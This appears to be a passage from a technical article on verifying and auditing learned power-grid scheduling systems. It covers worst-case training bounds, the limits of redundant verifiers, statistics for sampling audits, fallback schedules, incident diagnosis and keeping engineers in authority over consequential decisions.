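| 793 | 250 | 53.0 | 0.35 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

All violations are given in per unit. Worst-case training also eliminated every possible line overload on the 57-bus grid. On the 793-bus grid, worst-case training took 28 hours instead of 20.

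These reductions of one to two orders of magnitude may overstate how much safer the networks became, because a proven limit can be far above the worst possible violation and part of the improvement comes from networks that are easier to analyse. In 5,000 test cases on the 793-bus grid, the largest voltage violation was 0.01 with ordinary training and 0.05 with worst-case training. The true worst case lies between the largest violation in the tests and the proven limit. A limit of 0.35 is too loose to certify safe operation, since the permitted voltage band is often only 0.05 or 0.1 either side of nominal. Giraud and colleagues accept that the limit may have to fall further.

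The proof covers voltages, line currents and generator outputs on a fixed network, but not line failures, stability, ramp rates or loads above 100% of nominal. It also does not guarantee that customers receive the right amount of power. On the 793-bus grid, the active power at individual loads was off by about 15% on average. Giraud and colleagues plan to add ramp rates, but engineers first have to write each such requirement as a formula.

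Such a proof adds little safety when an operator can check every schedule before use, because the direct check is more precise. It is more useful when there is no time for that check, or when the operator needs to know in advance how bad a proposal could be.

### Why a second verifier adds little with the same data

A second solver can catch a programming error in the first, but not an error in the data file that both read. How much it helps therefore depends on how many of the missed errors come from the first solver's code.

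Suppose each of two verifiers misses 1% of unsafe schedules. If their misses are independent, 0.01% of unsafe schedules get past both. If half of each verifier's misses come from errors in data they share, about 0.5% get past both, or about 50 times as many.

Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, describes building a payment system for a restaurant and auditing it with an emulator, a program that imitates the payment company's service. The audit found seven gaps in how the system handled failures, but it could not find an error that the emulator shared with the code. Both were written for the wrong reply format. A single request to the company's own test service showed that a whole set of recovery steps could never run.

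A second verifier is most useful when it has separate evidence, such as relay settings read from the equipment, measured flows, or a neighbouring operator's network model. In Croatia, running another program on the model that omitted the busbar coupler would have repeated the mistake.

### Auditing the schedules that the system produced

An operator can also audit the whole system by running offline tests on a random sample of the schedules it has issued. With no deadline, engineers can use the full AC model, a long contingency list and dynamic simulation. The sample has to come from these schedules, not from random operating points.

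If a fraction $p$ of schedules would fail, the chance of finding no failure in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

With 3,000 samples and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. One failure would raise it to about 0.16%. At a rate of 0.1%, a system that issues a schedule every five minutes would still issue an unsafe one every three or four days, although most of these would do no harm.

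The samples also have to be independent. A run of 3,000 consecutive five-minute schedules covers just over ten days, and many of them will be nearly identical. If schedules from the same day always pass or fail together, 3,000 schedules from 100 days count as only 100 samples, and the bound rises to about 3%.

An average failure rate can hide a problem on rare days. If heat waves account for 1% of schedules, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 from heat waves. Finding no failures among those 30 only bounds the failure rate on such days at 9.5%. Engineers can sample more schedules from difficult days, as long as they weight the results accordingly when they estimate the overall rate.

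The bound counts only failures that the simulator can represent, so it misses any that stem from wrong relay settings in the plant models. Changes to the learned model, the constraints or the network can also make an audit outdated. Engineers who correct the system after an audit need a new sample, since they may have fixed only the cases they saw.

### The assurance and revision loop

No set of checks made in advance covers everything, so Krentsel and colleagues add an outer loop around the solver and verifier. In this loop, people use evidence from real operation to revise the requirements, the model or the check, and then run the solver again. Krentsel and colleagues also recommend running a new system in shadow mode before full use, so that it produces results but nobody acts on them. A grid operator can compare the new system's schedules with the ones in use. A small trial is harder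 to arrange on a real grid than in software, because all plants share the same frequency and a local failure can spread.

Once the system is in use, operators should check the assumptions behind each schedule. If a schedule relies on five plants to absorb reactive power, operators should measure whether they do. Krentsel and colleagues advise linking each alarm to a response agreed in advance. They also warn that monitors built from the same requirements and model may have the same omissions, so operators need independent measurements as well.

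One such response is to fall back to a conservative schedule, which could come from a conventional solver with wider margins and include the units that operators want to keep on. The fallback has to pass the same checks, and the grid has to be able to reach it in time. The extra gas plant that Spain's operators called on, for example, could not start in time. A useful fallback therefore needs some slow plants already running, which costs money even on days when the fallback isn't used.

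After an incident or a near miss, staff should first save the schedule, the input data and the version of the network model so they can then determine what to repair. The table adapts the diagnosis of Krentsel and colleagues to grid examples.

| Finding | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The check missed a violation of a written limit | A learned screen dropped a line limit | Correct the check and repeat it on past schedules |
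| No written limit covered the hazard | Nothing required the town's gas plant to run | Add a constraint |
| The model was wrong | Inverters disconnect at 0.7 per unit instead of 0.5 | Correct the data and recalculate every limit derived from them |
| A safeguard failed | An alarm appeared but made no sound | Change the alarm and rehearse the response |

Correcting only the failed schedule would leave the same gap open the next day. Because added rules can become outdated, Krentsel and colleagues want each lesson to have a stated scope, an owner and conditions for review. For example, the rule for the town's gas plant should be reviewed when the utility builds a third line.

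Software can do much of this work, including sorting alarms, running simulations and suggesting constraints. Krentsel and colleagues argue that accountable people must keep authority over decisions with serious consequences, though they need not review every step. On a grid, this means the system operator's engineers approve changes to the constraints and the model, and decide how much freedom the learned system has. Control-room staff must be able to reject a schedule and order the fallback. Regulators set the reliability standard the operator has to meet and the rules for who pays for it. Plant owners and software suppliers should provide evidence but not have the final say on whether their own products are safe enough.

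Krentsel and colleagues would restrict software to actions that people can reverse when nobody is available to settle a question. By that standard, software could slightly change a generator's output on its own but would need approval to shut down a plant that takes hours to restart. Staff also need regular practice at scheduling by hand, because automation otherwise leaves them with only the rare, difficult cases and little experience to handle them.
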